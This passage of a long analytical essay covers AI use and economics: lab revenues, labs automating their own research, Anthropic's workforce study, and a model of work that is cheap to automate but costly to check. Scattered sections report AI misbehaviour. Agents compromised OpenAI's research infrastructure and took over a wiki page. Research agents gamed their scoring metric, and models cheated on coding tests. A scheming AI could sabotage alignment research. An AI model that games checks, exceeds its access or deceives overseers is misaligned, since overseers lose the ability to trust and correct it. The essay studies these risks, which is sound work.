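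The Index's API sample also covers only traffic that companies send directly to Anthropic. It excludes usage through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon may use it for quite different work from a startup that connects to Anthropic directly.

Other labs' users probably differ even more, judging by the different occupations that rank highest for Claude and for Copilot. EMARKETER forecasts four times as much weekly use for Gemini as for Claude. An index built from Gemini or ChatGPT use might show much less programming, though it would also include more tasks that nobody would otherwise have paid a worker to do.

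High revenue doesn't guarantee high profits either. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to 吕. Its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third. OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp. The employee who spends $1,500 a month on Claude Code also uses a lot of computing, so the labs' profit from coding may be much less impressive than their sales.

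### Did programmers just start earlier?

Programmers might lead in using AI simply because they already knew how to install such tools and connect them to their work. Many also heard about the tools from other programmers. If familiarity were the main reason, other professions would catch up as they learned, and the early data would be a poor guide to which work is easiest or most profitable to automate.

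Several findings support this explanation. US states with a larger share of technical workers use Claude more, and Appel and colleagues calculate that this alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference between states. In the March data, people who had used Claude for at least six months brought it more work and succeeded more often than newer users, by three to four percentage points even on the same task. Practice could explain this, but people who got poor results are also more likely to have stopped using Claude within six months.

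Software's continued large share of Claude's use is harder to explain by familiarity alone. That share should have fallen as more people joined. It did fall in chat, from a peak of 40% in March 2025 to 35% in February 2026, but much of the programming moved to the API, where its share was rising. In the June data, computer and mathematical occupations still accounted for about 30% of Claude's use, compared with 4% of US employment.

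Total wages don't explain software's lead. Office and administrative workers earn about 45% more in total than computer and mathematical workers, yet in November 2025 the API had more than three times as many records of software tasks as of office tasks. Per dollar of US wages, software had about five times as many records. The comparison is rough because Claude's customers are worldwide and agents inflate the number of software records. But in chat, where agents inflate the count less, the ratio was higher, at about six and a half.

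Programmers keep using Claude even though it often fails them. Claude rated its own work as successful in 61% of software requests in the November chats, compared with 78% of requests about everyday personal matters. These self-ratings are weak evidence, but the lower rate for software is plausible because those requests were harder. People may tolerate more failures in programming because tests catch many of them with little effort. If so, easy checking would help explain why customers spend money on AI for programming as well as why labs train models for it, and programming's lead would last longer than one based only on familiarity.

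Cowork should offer a better test of whether inexperience explains office workers' low spending on AI, because it gives them the kind of agent that programmers got first. Anthropic reports in its filing that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". That supports the inexperience explanation, although Cowork started with far more existing customers to sell to. The spending data so far give it less support, since enterprise users without Claude Code still averaged under $75 a month more than half a year after Cowork's release in January 2026. If that figure stays low once office workers have had a year or two to learn, inexperience will be a much less convincing explanation. But Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application in September, which may make the two products harder to compare.

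## Automation of the labs' own research

Labs that sell agents to programmers also use them heavily, and none of that use appears in their revenue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, about what the average US software developer earns. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its prices, but it could have sold some of that computing to customers.

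### Why a lab automates its own work early

The wage formula would rank AI research low as a target because few people do it, even though they are very well paid. Automating it is valuable to a lab mostly because of what the research improves. If an agent found a way to get the same results with 5% less computing, OpenAI would save about $950 million of the $19 billion it was expected to spend on research computing in 2026, even if the agent replaced no researchers.

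Anthropic calls discoveries that make training more efficient "compute multipliers". Tom Brown, one of its founders, explained them in a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed. With a multiplier of four, a lab can train the same model with a quarter of the computing, or train a better model with the same amount. Multipliers compound, so ten separate improvements of 10% would make training about 2.6 times as efficient. A better model improves every product built on it.

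Much of this work is also easy to check. A lab can run a new training method and the old one, then compare how much computing each uses. Brown's example was getting Claude to run on AMD's chips. Supporting a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but Anthropic's Mythos model did it in three days with almost no human help. Brown was selling shares and presumably picked a favourable example. Still, a lab can check this kind of work by testing whether the software gives the right answers on the new chip and timing how fast it runs.

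The lab also avoids many of the obstacles that slow other buyers down. Its staff already understand the tools, and they can use a model before customers get it. The companies that Anthropic interviewed often had to reorganise people's roles to get the most value from Claude. A lab has to do that too, but it can change the model at the same time. Mistakes can still disrupt a lab's work. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

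Automated research is awkward to sell because the most eager buyers may be rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest models would give users weaker help with frontier AI development, without telling them, because recent models could speed up their own development. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected that the leading lab was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Anthropic backed down after many researchers protested.

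Investors are also funding companies outside the big labs that want to automate research. The Information reports that Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million and Inherent $50 million, while Ricursive raised $300 million for AI tools that design chips.

### What the labs say they are aiming for

These companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors. Anthropic also calls this "closing the loop". *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, puts it last on a timeline, after chatbots and today's autonomous agents, and gives its date as "20XX?". By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase (Fortune, 2026).

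Mowshowitz, who went through Anthropic's share-sale filing in detail, concludes that closing the loop is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. This is his summary, and companies preparing to sell shares have to warn investors about almost anything that could go wrong, including losing to rivals. But Brown's statement in the investor video that "Claude will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself" supports his reading.

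The filing also lists this process, recursive self-improvement, among its safety risks, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), Ortutay reports that Anthropic warns its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

Anthropic's forecasts are hard to reconcile. In May 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later he co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, which describes three possible futures. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the essay's most likely scenario is one in which AI keeps speeding up software engineering while people stay in control of model research. Clark may have been giving a personal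 view in May, or the essay may cover a shorter period.

OpenAI set goals of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, it has reached this first goal. Fortune (2026) reports that the 2028 system would also set its own research questions.

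That goes well beyond what OpenAI's agents do now. High-level planning accounts for very little of what they write, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully. OpenAI also says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

Google DeepMind has been more cautious in public. At Davos in January 2026, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could run without people. He expected coding and mathematics to be easier to automate than natural science because their results are easier to verify. AlphaEvolve, a system the company announced in 2025, works on that kind of problem. A Gemini model proposes changes to a program, an automatic checker scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve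 made one important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Wilmers and colleagues studied how AI agents had affected work at Anthropic. They used employment records, logs of Claude use, calendars, Slack activity, a staff survey, interviewers' scorecards and 17 interviews. By August 2026, agents started by employees were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a detailed summary on PyTorchKR, a Korean programming forum.

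The six-to-one ratio depends on how the researchers counted. They added up the time of every helper that an agent started, so ten helpers running for an hour count as ten hours. They left out waits of more than 30 minutes, but if they kept the shorter ones, some of the agents' hours were idle, because sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person. But the ratio also excludes agents that run with no employee directing them, as 华尔街见闻 points out. The ratio therefore measures how much employees use agents, and is a poor guide to how many people the agents could replace.

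Code changes per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. To separate the effect of AI from the company's rapid growth, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had started using agents regularly with 74 who hadn't. Those who started added much more code, and engineers later deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human-written code. But engineers chose when to start using agents, and may have done so when they had a lot of code to write. Deletions are also an imperfect measure of quality, since somebody has to notice a fault before removing it.

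Reading won't reveal many of those faults. Non-technical staff would need half their week to read their agents' output, though the time differs greatly between departments. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists these differences.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
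| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, an engineer would need more than 168 hours, the length of a full week, to read everything their agents write in a week. Engineers don't need to read it all if tests catch the errors, and much of the text is probably intermediate work. Finance staff presumably have fewer tests to rely on, but their agents already write more than they could read in a full working week.

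Employees have become something like managers. The share of their chats with Claude about planning, reviewing or monitoring agents' work rose from 10% to 22%. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) calls this 22% of employees' time, but the figure comes from a program that classified 2,000 one-line chat summaries.) Agents are also bad at showing what is urgent. One engineer compared them to children who demand help with a juice box as loudly as with a bleeding finger. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026).

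Junior staff made up 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, with little change in other departments. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI.

But Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff grew as fast, the number of juniors roughly doubled even as their share fell by a third. The study is therefore evidence that a fast-growing lab now prefers experienced people, not that it has got rid of its juniors. Hochstein is concerned about the longer term, because senior engineers have to start as juniors. Anthropic's managers increasingly look for judgement, which people also need to check the agents' work.

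Outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing in a Guardian article that Bot Mutiny summarises. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors are attracted to a company that needs fewer people for each dollar it earns. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year. Anthropic also published only totals and charts, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

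### Faster code is easier to score than good values

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to *The Research Loop*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. The speed-up depends partly on how inefficient the original code was, so the 17-fold increase between the two models doesn't mean that research as a whole became 17 times faster. But developers can check whether the new code is faster by timing it.

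Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, has no measure of success as simple as elapsed time. A lab can count how often a model lies in a set of test situations, but it wants to know how the model will behave in situations it hasn't tested, and a model that does well may have learned only what the test rewards.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma.

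The audits exposed a weakness that the test had missed, so researchers can measure alignment to some extent. But somebody had to distrust the test score and arrange another check, which an agent instructed only to raise that score would have had no reason to do.

As with the faulty invoice tests, false successes can outnumber real ones when real ones are rare. Suppose agents try 1,000 training methods, of which 10 make a model more honest and 50 only teach it to pass the honesty test. An audit that caught 90% of the false successes would leave 10 real and 5 false. But if the agents could see the audit results and keep revising their methods, they could learn to pass the audit too. The next training run would expose a false speed-up, but a false improvement in honesty might go unnoticed until the model met a situation that neither the test nor the audit covered.

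### Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, argues in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that trying to do so is very important, because alignment research will fall behind if AI speeds up only capability research. He thinks labs have a real chance of succeeding but could fail in several ways. People might be unable to tell good research from bad. A scheming AI, which pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own goals, might sabotage the work or hold back its best ideas. Labs might also not give the work enough time and computing power.

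The checking problem is more serious for some kinds of research than for others. Carlsmith compares experiments on AI models to ordinary science, where other researchers can repeat a result or test its predictions. Conceptual work is harder to judge. For example, researchers can't easily use an experiment or a proof to settle whether a method of oversight would still work on a model far more capable than its overseers. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of judging the conceptual work. Researchers could, for instance, plant errors in a piece of work and measure how often reviewers find them with AI assistance.

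John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had taken a more pessimistic view a few months earlier in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He thinks the more likely failure is that an AI with no secret plan produces plausible but wrong research and the lab believes it. Catching scheming AIs wouldn't prevent that. Carlsmith's approach would help only if the mistakes that matter resemble the ones researchers know how to plant. Wentworth's argument seems stronger for problems nobody has thought of yet.

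In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic tried automating some of its experimental work. It asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that it closed. Human researchers had reached 23% after a week, and the Claude agents reached 97%.

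The agents also found ways to avoid solving the problem. On maths questions, one found that the most common answer was usually right and instructed the strong model to ignore its weaker teacher. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it applied the agents' best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search for better methods once people have reduced an alignment problem to a score, but much weaker evidence that they can choose the right score.

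OpenAI is building an automated researcher partly to use it for alignment, but warns that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Scientific American reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research can catch up. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic won't slow down alone. A lab racing its rivals therefore has a strong incentive to automate the research that shows results soonest.

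### Who outside a lab can inspect this work

No customer reviews a model that a lab uses only for its own research. The most direct U.S. rule on this internal use is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. The labs write these summaries themselves, the public can't request them, and the law gives the office no power to test the models.

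The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers, which let it demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But the Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. A lab could therefore argue that a model it uses only to build the next one falls outside the law.

Securities law requires Anthropic to disclose risks to investors, and Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk disclosures in the company's 335-page filing. Investors can sue if a filing misleads them, but its cover page carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect a majority of its directors. Mowshowitz considers the trust better suited to corporate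 governance than to AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Other inspection depends on the labs' consent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company. This could give them a much better view than a written summary. OpenAI says the law should require labs to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and has started publishing its own figures. But voluntary disclosure has limits. The week OpenAI released those figures, Fortune described evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company hadn't disclosed it.

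Inspectors would also need to see more than a lab's most dangerous model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after finding preliminary evidence that it had critical hacking abilities. In the following week, researchers' use of computing for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

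## A model of work that is cheap to automate and costly to check

AI research is one of many kinds of work in which machines could produce results faster than people can check them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model how this might spread. They argue that AI is making work much cheaper to do but not much cheaper to check, and that companies will therefore use more and more unchecked output.

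### Two tests and four zones

The model has two tests for every task. The first is whether an AI agent can do the task for less than a person's wage ($c_A < w$). The second is whether somebody can check the result for less than the most anyone would pay for the check ($c_H < B$). Restrepo's cost rule includes only the first test.

The automatable share of tasks, $m_A$, is the fraction that pass the first test, and the checkable share, $m_H$, is the fraction that pass the second. Catalini and colleagues call these "agent measurability" and "human measurability", and they call the difference the measurability gap:

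$$\Delta m = m_A - m_H$$

Suppose an economy has ten tasks. AI can do seven of them for less than a worker's pay, people can afford to check four of the ten, and three meet both conditions. The table sorts the tasks into the model's four zones, with invented examples.

| Zone | Catalini, Hui and Wu's name | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate, affordable to check | Safe Industrial Zone | 3 | Fixing software errors, matching invoices, converting files |
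| Cheap to automate, too costly to check | Runaway Risk Zone | 4 | Drafting contracts, screening job applicants, forecasting sales, giving pension advice |
| Costly to automate, affordable to check | Human Artisan Zone | 1 | Mending a leaking pipe |
| Costly to automate, too costly to check | Pure Tacit Zone | 2 | Running a company, counselling a couple |

The gap is 0.7 − 0.4, or 0.3, which is smaller than the 0.4 of tasks in the risk zone. This is because the gap also subtracts the pipe repair, which people can check but AI can't do, even though checking that repair doesn't make an unread contract any safer. The better measure of risk is the automatable share minus the share that pass both tests, which is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

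Catalini and colleagues point this out themselves, but still use the net gap in their equation for alignment, by which they mean how closely AI's work follows what people intended. On a scale from 0 to 1, they expect it to settle at

$$\tau^* = \frac{T}{T + \eta \, \Delta m}$$

where $T$ is the share of people's time that goes into steering and checking AI, and $\eta$ is how quickly AI drifts away from people's intentions when nobody corrects it. (They count a negative gap as zero.) Now suppose the economy had four risky tasks and four like the pipe repair. The gap would be zero and the equation would predict perfect alignment, although nobody was checking the four risky tasks. They defend the net gap on the grounds that the two measures converge as AI becomes able to do everything. That makes it a reasonable measure for the distant future they have in mind, but a poor one for an economy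 that still needs plumbers.

### Why they expect the gap to widen

In the simplest version of the model, the cost of automating a task is its difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, divided by the computing and knowledge available. The automatable share therefore grows in proportion to computing until it reaches 100%. Taken literally, the formula implies that 43% more computing would be enough to go from seven automatable tasks to all ten, including the pipe repair. It illustrates that automation gets cheaper but is not suitable for predicting when.

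The cost of checking has a different formula:

$$c_H = \frac{w \, t}{S}$$

Here $w$ is the pay of the expert who checks, $t$ is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, and $S$ is the expert's experience. The delay $t$ includes more than the time a lawyer spends reading. A lawyer may read two contracts in 90 minutes each, but if one could lead to a dispute ten years later, it is far more costly to check in the model, because whoever approved it is responsible for it throughout. The formula therefore combines the cost of looking for errors with the cost of missing them, which the customer's rule kept separate as $C$ and $pL$.

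More computing does nothing to increase $S$, and Catalini and colleagues expect automation to reduce it. They assume that people gain experience by doing routine work or by practising on simulated work, and that experience fades at a rate $d$. In the long run it settles at

$$S^* = \frac{T_m + T_{sim}}{d}$$

where $T_m$ is the time people spend on routine work and $T_{sim}$ is the time they spend on practice. If AI takes over half of the routine work and people don't practise instead, experience eventually halves and checking costs double. Suppose the four checkable tasks cost $20, $40, $60 and $90 to check, and nobody will pay more than $100. After the costs double, only the first two are still checkable.

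They call this the "missing junior loop". The fall in junior hiring at Anthropic and in the ADP payroll data fits the first half of the argument. The second half, that too few people will be able to check AI's work, would take many years to show up, and neither dataset measures how well people check it.

They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which a lawyer who corrects AI's drafts produces the examples that train AI to do without the lawyer. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini says he expects this to spread from software to legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage. He calls the argument that taste or judgement will protect professionals "mostly cope". Wu (2026) summarises the reasoning as "If it can be measured, it can be industrialized" in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, her slides for a Californian town hall.

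But a lawyer's corrections are also a record of what AI gets wrong, which makes the next draft easier to check. Catalini and colleagues recommend that companies collect such records. The codifier's curse speeds up automation, but whether it widens the gap depends on whether the cost of automating falls faster than the cost of checking.

### When skipping the check pays

None of this explains why a company would use AI work that is too expensive to check. In the earlier example, a contract cost $225 with checked AI and $160 with a lawyer. Suppose the company skips the check, and 10% of the AI's drafts contain an error that costs $5,000. Each contract then costs $5 for the AI plus an average of $500 in losses. If the company bears the whole loss, that total of $505 is more than it would pay for either checked AI or a lawyer.

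If the contracts are tenancy agreements and the tenants bear nine tenths of the loss, the company's own cost is $5 plus $50, or $55. It saves $105 on each agreement compared with using a lawyer, while the tenants lose $450. The table shows the company's cost for three ways of sharing the losses. Its figures leave out the lawyer's own mistakes and are based on a check that catches four errors in five.

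| Share of losses the company bears | AI without a check | AI with a check | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $505 | $225 | $160 |
| One third | $172 | $158 | $160 |
| One tenth | $55 | $135 | $160 |

The technology is the same in every row, but as the company bears less of the loss, its cheapest choice changes from the lawyer to checked AI and then to unchecked AI. With these figures, unchecked AI is cheapest whenever the company bears less than 30% of the loss.

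Catalini and colleagues call the harm from unchecked work a "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a harm that falls on people outside a transaction, and this one is a "Trojan Horse" because bad output looks like good output when it arrives. One of their examples is a tutoring model that keeps pupils engaged by giving them the answers, so its satisfaction scores rise while the pupils learn less. They think that if this became common enough, it could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply while people get less and less of what they wanted.

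Their term covers at least three different situations. The landlord in the example shifts its losses to tenants. A school that buys the tutoring model may bear much of the harm itself without knowing it. A company may know the risk, bear all of it, and reasonably decide that a check isn't worth the money. Only the landlord's case is an externality in the usual sense. The school needs better information, and the company's decision doesn't need correcting.

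One of the paper's historical examples shows why this matters. The pricing algorithm of Zillow, the property company, systematically overvalued homes until its house-buying business collapsed in 2021. Zillow was buying the homes with its own money, so it had a strong financial reason to notice the errors. The case is good evidence that a company can trust a flawed model for too long, but not that companies will keep using one after the losses arrive.

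The formal model also has trouble with unchecked work that turns out to be fine. It measures the harm as

$$X = (1 - \tau)(1 - s)L$$

where $L$ is the number of agents at work, $s$ is the share of their work that people can afford to check, and $\tau$ is alignment. Suppose 100 agents work on each of the seven automatable tasks and alignment is 0.9. Then 400 agents do unchecked work, and a tenth of it, equal to the work of 40 agents, goes against what people wanted. But the equation for output counts only checked work, so the other 360 agents produce nothing either. In the tenancy example, that would make the nine sound agreements in every ten worthless because nobody read them. It would also leave the landlord with no reason to use unchecked AI in the first place.

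Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, had similar doubts in *Import AI 447* (Clark 2026). He found the paper fun and took its warning seriously, but wondered whether it was partly "theory slop". He thought the economic theory was there more "for the performance of theory" than to support the argument. He also thought parts read as if AI had written them, and the paper acknowledges help with the manuscript from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. His criticism of the mathematics seems fair, but the argument about shifted losses needs only the arithmetic in the table, which doesn't depend on the equations for output or alignment.

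### Rewards for the part that can be measured

The way companies reward people can also lead them to neglect quality, even when they don't shift the losses to anyone else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. A geography teacher in South Carolina had recently gone further and given her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

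The formal version is about a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care he takes. Suppose the builder is happy to work 40 hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them between care and speed, and the value of the job is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. If he follows the owner's request to split his time equally, the value is 20 × 20, or 400. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing early, every hour spent on care costs the builder money, so he puts all his time into speed and the value is zero.

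Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case pays a fixed fee and no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The case is extreme, because a job done without care is worth nothing and the builder can move his effort freely between the two. More generally, they show that the reward for one part of a job should be weaker when the other parts that compete for the worker's attention are harder to measure. They cite some supporting evidence from electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent representatives when they found it hard to measure what each person sold.

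This applies fairly directly to the people who check AI's work. One company in Anthropic's interviews considered offering reviewers gift cards to approve twice as many AI-processed documents. The company can count documents but can't easily see how carefully reviewers read them, so rewarding volume would probably make them read less carefully, and a fixed salary would be safer.

The result applies less exactly to the AI itself. A model in training doesn't have 40 hours to divide, and it may learn to write contracts that are both quick to produce and sound. Quality suffers if the checker never scores it, as with the expiring leases in the bakery spreadsheet, or if neglecting it raises the score. In those cases a lab can't use a fixed fee instead, because reinforcement learning strengthens only what the checker rewards.

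Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Giving the measured work to AI and the rest to salaried people looks a lot like this, and it could work well where the tasks are separate, such as taking bookings and calming an angry guest. It doesn't help when AI drafts a contract, because the person responsible for quality still has to read it.

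### Can people check much more than they do now?

In the paper's model, people can check more of AI's work if they have better tools or more practice, and the question is whether they can keep up. MIT Sloan's press release about the paper, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), is less careful and states that the time a person needs to check AI's work is "fixed by biology".

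The claim that human checking doesn't scale is partly true by definition. When a check becomes automatic, as when a program runs a set of tests, Catalini and colleagues stop counting it as human checking and count it as ordinary work that machines can do. The human checking that remains is whatever machines can't yet do, so machines can't speed it up. What matters is how much remains. Very little remained for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where people had to confirm only the formal statement. Catalini and colleagues accept that cases like this, which they call "easy verification", are safe, and note that people can use an answer without understanding how the AI found it.

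When a person still has to check the AI's work, they can check a sample. A landlord that uses AI to produce 10,000 tenancy agreements could pay a lawyer $12,000 to read 100 of them, or $1.20 for each agreement produced. If 10% of the agreements have an error, the lawyer will usually find between 4 and 16, which is enough to show that the tool isn't reliable. The sample costs hardly any more when the AI writes more agreements, so in this sense human checking scales very well.

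Sampling measures how common errors are but leaves almost all of them uncorrected. In this example, about 990 faulty agreements would still go out unless the landlord stopped using the tool. Sampling also fails when errors are rare and very costly. If one agreement in 10,000 contains a mistake that costs $5 million, the average loss is $500 per agreement, but a sample of 100 would miss the mistake 99% of the time.

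Better tools could help with both problems. Catalini compares the ideal tool to a cockpit, which summarises what a complicated machine is doing and alerts the pilot to anything unusual. Anthropic's employees have started building such monitors for their own agents. How well these tools work depends on how they define "unusual", and an agreement with a missing clause may look normal.

Simulated practice is probably the weaker remedy. Catalini and colleagues want simulators for office work, like the ones pilots train on, to replace the experience that junior staff no longer get. But they note that if a simulation captures a task perfectly, AI can learn the task from it. Simulated practice would therefore work best for the tasks that least need human checkers. It could still help people maintain their skills, as it does for pilots who fly mostly on autopilot.

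The simplest way for AI to need less checking is to make fewer mistakes. If only 3% of the unchecked contracts had a $5,000 error, instead of 10%, each contract would cost $155 even if the company bore every loss, slightly less than using the lawyer. The model accounts for this only through its single number for alignment. It therefore puts a contract tool that is wrong once in a thousand times in the same risk zone as one that is wrong a third of the time, so an unchecked task in that zone isn't necessarily dangerous.

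### Can AI check AI?

If people can't read everything a model produces, a company can have a second model check it for a few dollars. Catalini and colleagues call this check an illusion, arguing that two models with similar designs and training data have the same blind spots, so the second will tend to approve the first one's mistakes. The company then stops looking for mistakes because it believes somebody has checked the work.

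Whether a second model can replace the lawyer depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the second model costs $5 per contract and the company bears all the losses. If it catches four of every five errors, as the lawyer did, 2% of contracts still contain an error and the total cost is $110 per contract, compared with $160 for a lawyer. If it makes most of the same mistakes as the first model and catches only one error in five, 8% still contain an error and the total is $410. The paper represents this overlap as a "correlation penalty" that makes AI drift faster when AI does the checking. It assumes that the penalty is much greater than one but doesn't measure it.

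The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's freelance work as people did. This is evidence that AI checkers can be too lenient, and it supports the concern about false confidence. But it doesn't show that the judge failed because it was trained on the same data as the model it was judging. It may just have been bad at inspecting 3D files.

One of the paper's own examples suggests the opposite. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, models learned to cheat on coding tests instead of repairing the code. The researchers caught this by using another model to read their reasoning. An AI checker can evidently catch things that the tests miss, at least when it sees the reasoning as well as the result.

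*Theory Slop*, a blog post drafted with Claude's help, makes the more basic objection that AI as capable as the paper assumes should be able to check its own work, which would remove the bottleneck. This is persuasive for ordinary mistakes, since a model that writes better contracts should also be better at finding faults in them, but less so if the model has learned the wrong goal. For example, a tutoring model that has learned to keep pupils happy instead of teaching them could check its own lessons competently and approve them because they keep pupils happy.

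Catalini and colleagues advise investors to look for checks that are independent of the model doing the work, but concede that the future may inevitably rely on AI to verify AI. Researchers could use Carlsmith's idea of planting errors to test how independent such checks are. They would count how many of the errors two models from the same lab both miss, then repeat the count with two models from different labs. Unless the models missed the same errors much more often than chance would produce, the case against AI checkers would be a good deal weaker than Catalini and colleagues suggest.

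### Liability and insurance

The most direct remedy for the problem in the tenancy example is to make the company pay for the harm. In the model, liability raises $B$, the amount a company will spend on checking, because a missed error costs it more. Catalini prefers liability to confining AI to tools that assist people. According to MIT Sloan, he thinks competition would make such limits hard to maintain.

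In the example, liability alone would protect the tenants but wouldn't produce much checking. A landlord that bore all the losses would go back to the lawyer, and would pay for checked AI only if it bore between 30% and 35% of them. Better tools alone wouldn't do much either. If a tool cut the time for a check from 90 minutes to 30, a landlord that bore a tenth of the losses would pay $55 per agreement with or without the check, so it would have no reason to check. With both the tool and full liability, the landlord would choose checked AI, which would cost it $145, less than the lawyer and far less than unchecked AI.

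*Theory Slop* objects that much of this liability already exists. Lawyers, doctors and engineers sign off on their work and can lose their licences, so it is hardly rational for them to use AI without checking it. This is a good objection for work that needs a licensed person's signature, and it is consistent with the model. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to keep hiring expert checkers where failure is expensive for them, as in healthcare, finance and defence. They expect problems where harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. For example, people who screen job applicants don't need a professional licence, and an applicant rejected by a faulty model will probably never find out why.

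Whoever is liable also has to be able to pay. If a faulty clause surfaces after eight years, the company that used it may no longer exist. Catalini and colleagues therefore suggest compulsory insurance, or requiring companies to set aside money in proportion to how many agents they run and how much harm those agents could do. They also expect AI companies to start selling guaranteed results and paying for any errors. A seller that checked its work better would have fewer claims and could charge less, so customers wouldn't have to judge the quality of the work themselves.

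Insurance would work well for independent errors. An insurer covering 10,000 unchecked agreements a year, with a 10% chance of a $5,000 error in each, would expect to pay $5 million, and the actual total would rarely differ by more than about $300,000. But thousands of companies may use the same model. If instead there were a one-in-ten chance each year that the model put the same faulty clause in every agreement, the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $50 million in a bad one. The average annual payout would be the same, but far fewer insurers could survive the bad years. The paper acknowledges that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks from very advanced AI.

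Insurers also need a record of past losses to set a price. Catalini and colleagues want governments to require standard incident reports and logs of what agents did, and they doubt that the market would form without them. A year or two of such reports might be enough for software faults or wrong invoices, but losses from pension advice might not appear for 20 years, by which time companies would have replaced the model many times. Insurance would therefore take longest to arrive for the work that customers already find hardest to check.

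## Whether automation is moving into work with weak oversight

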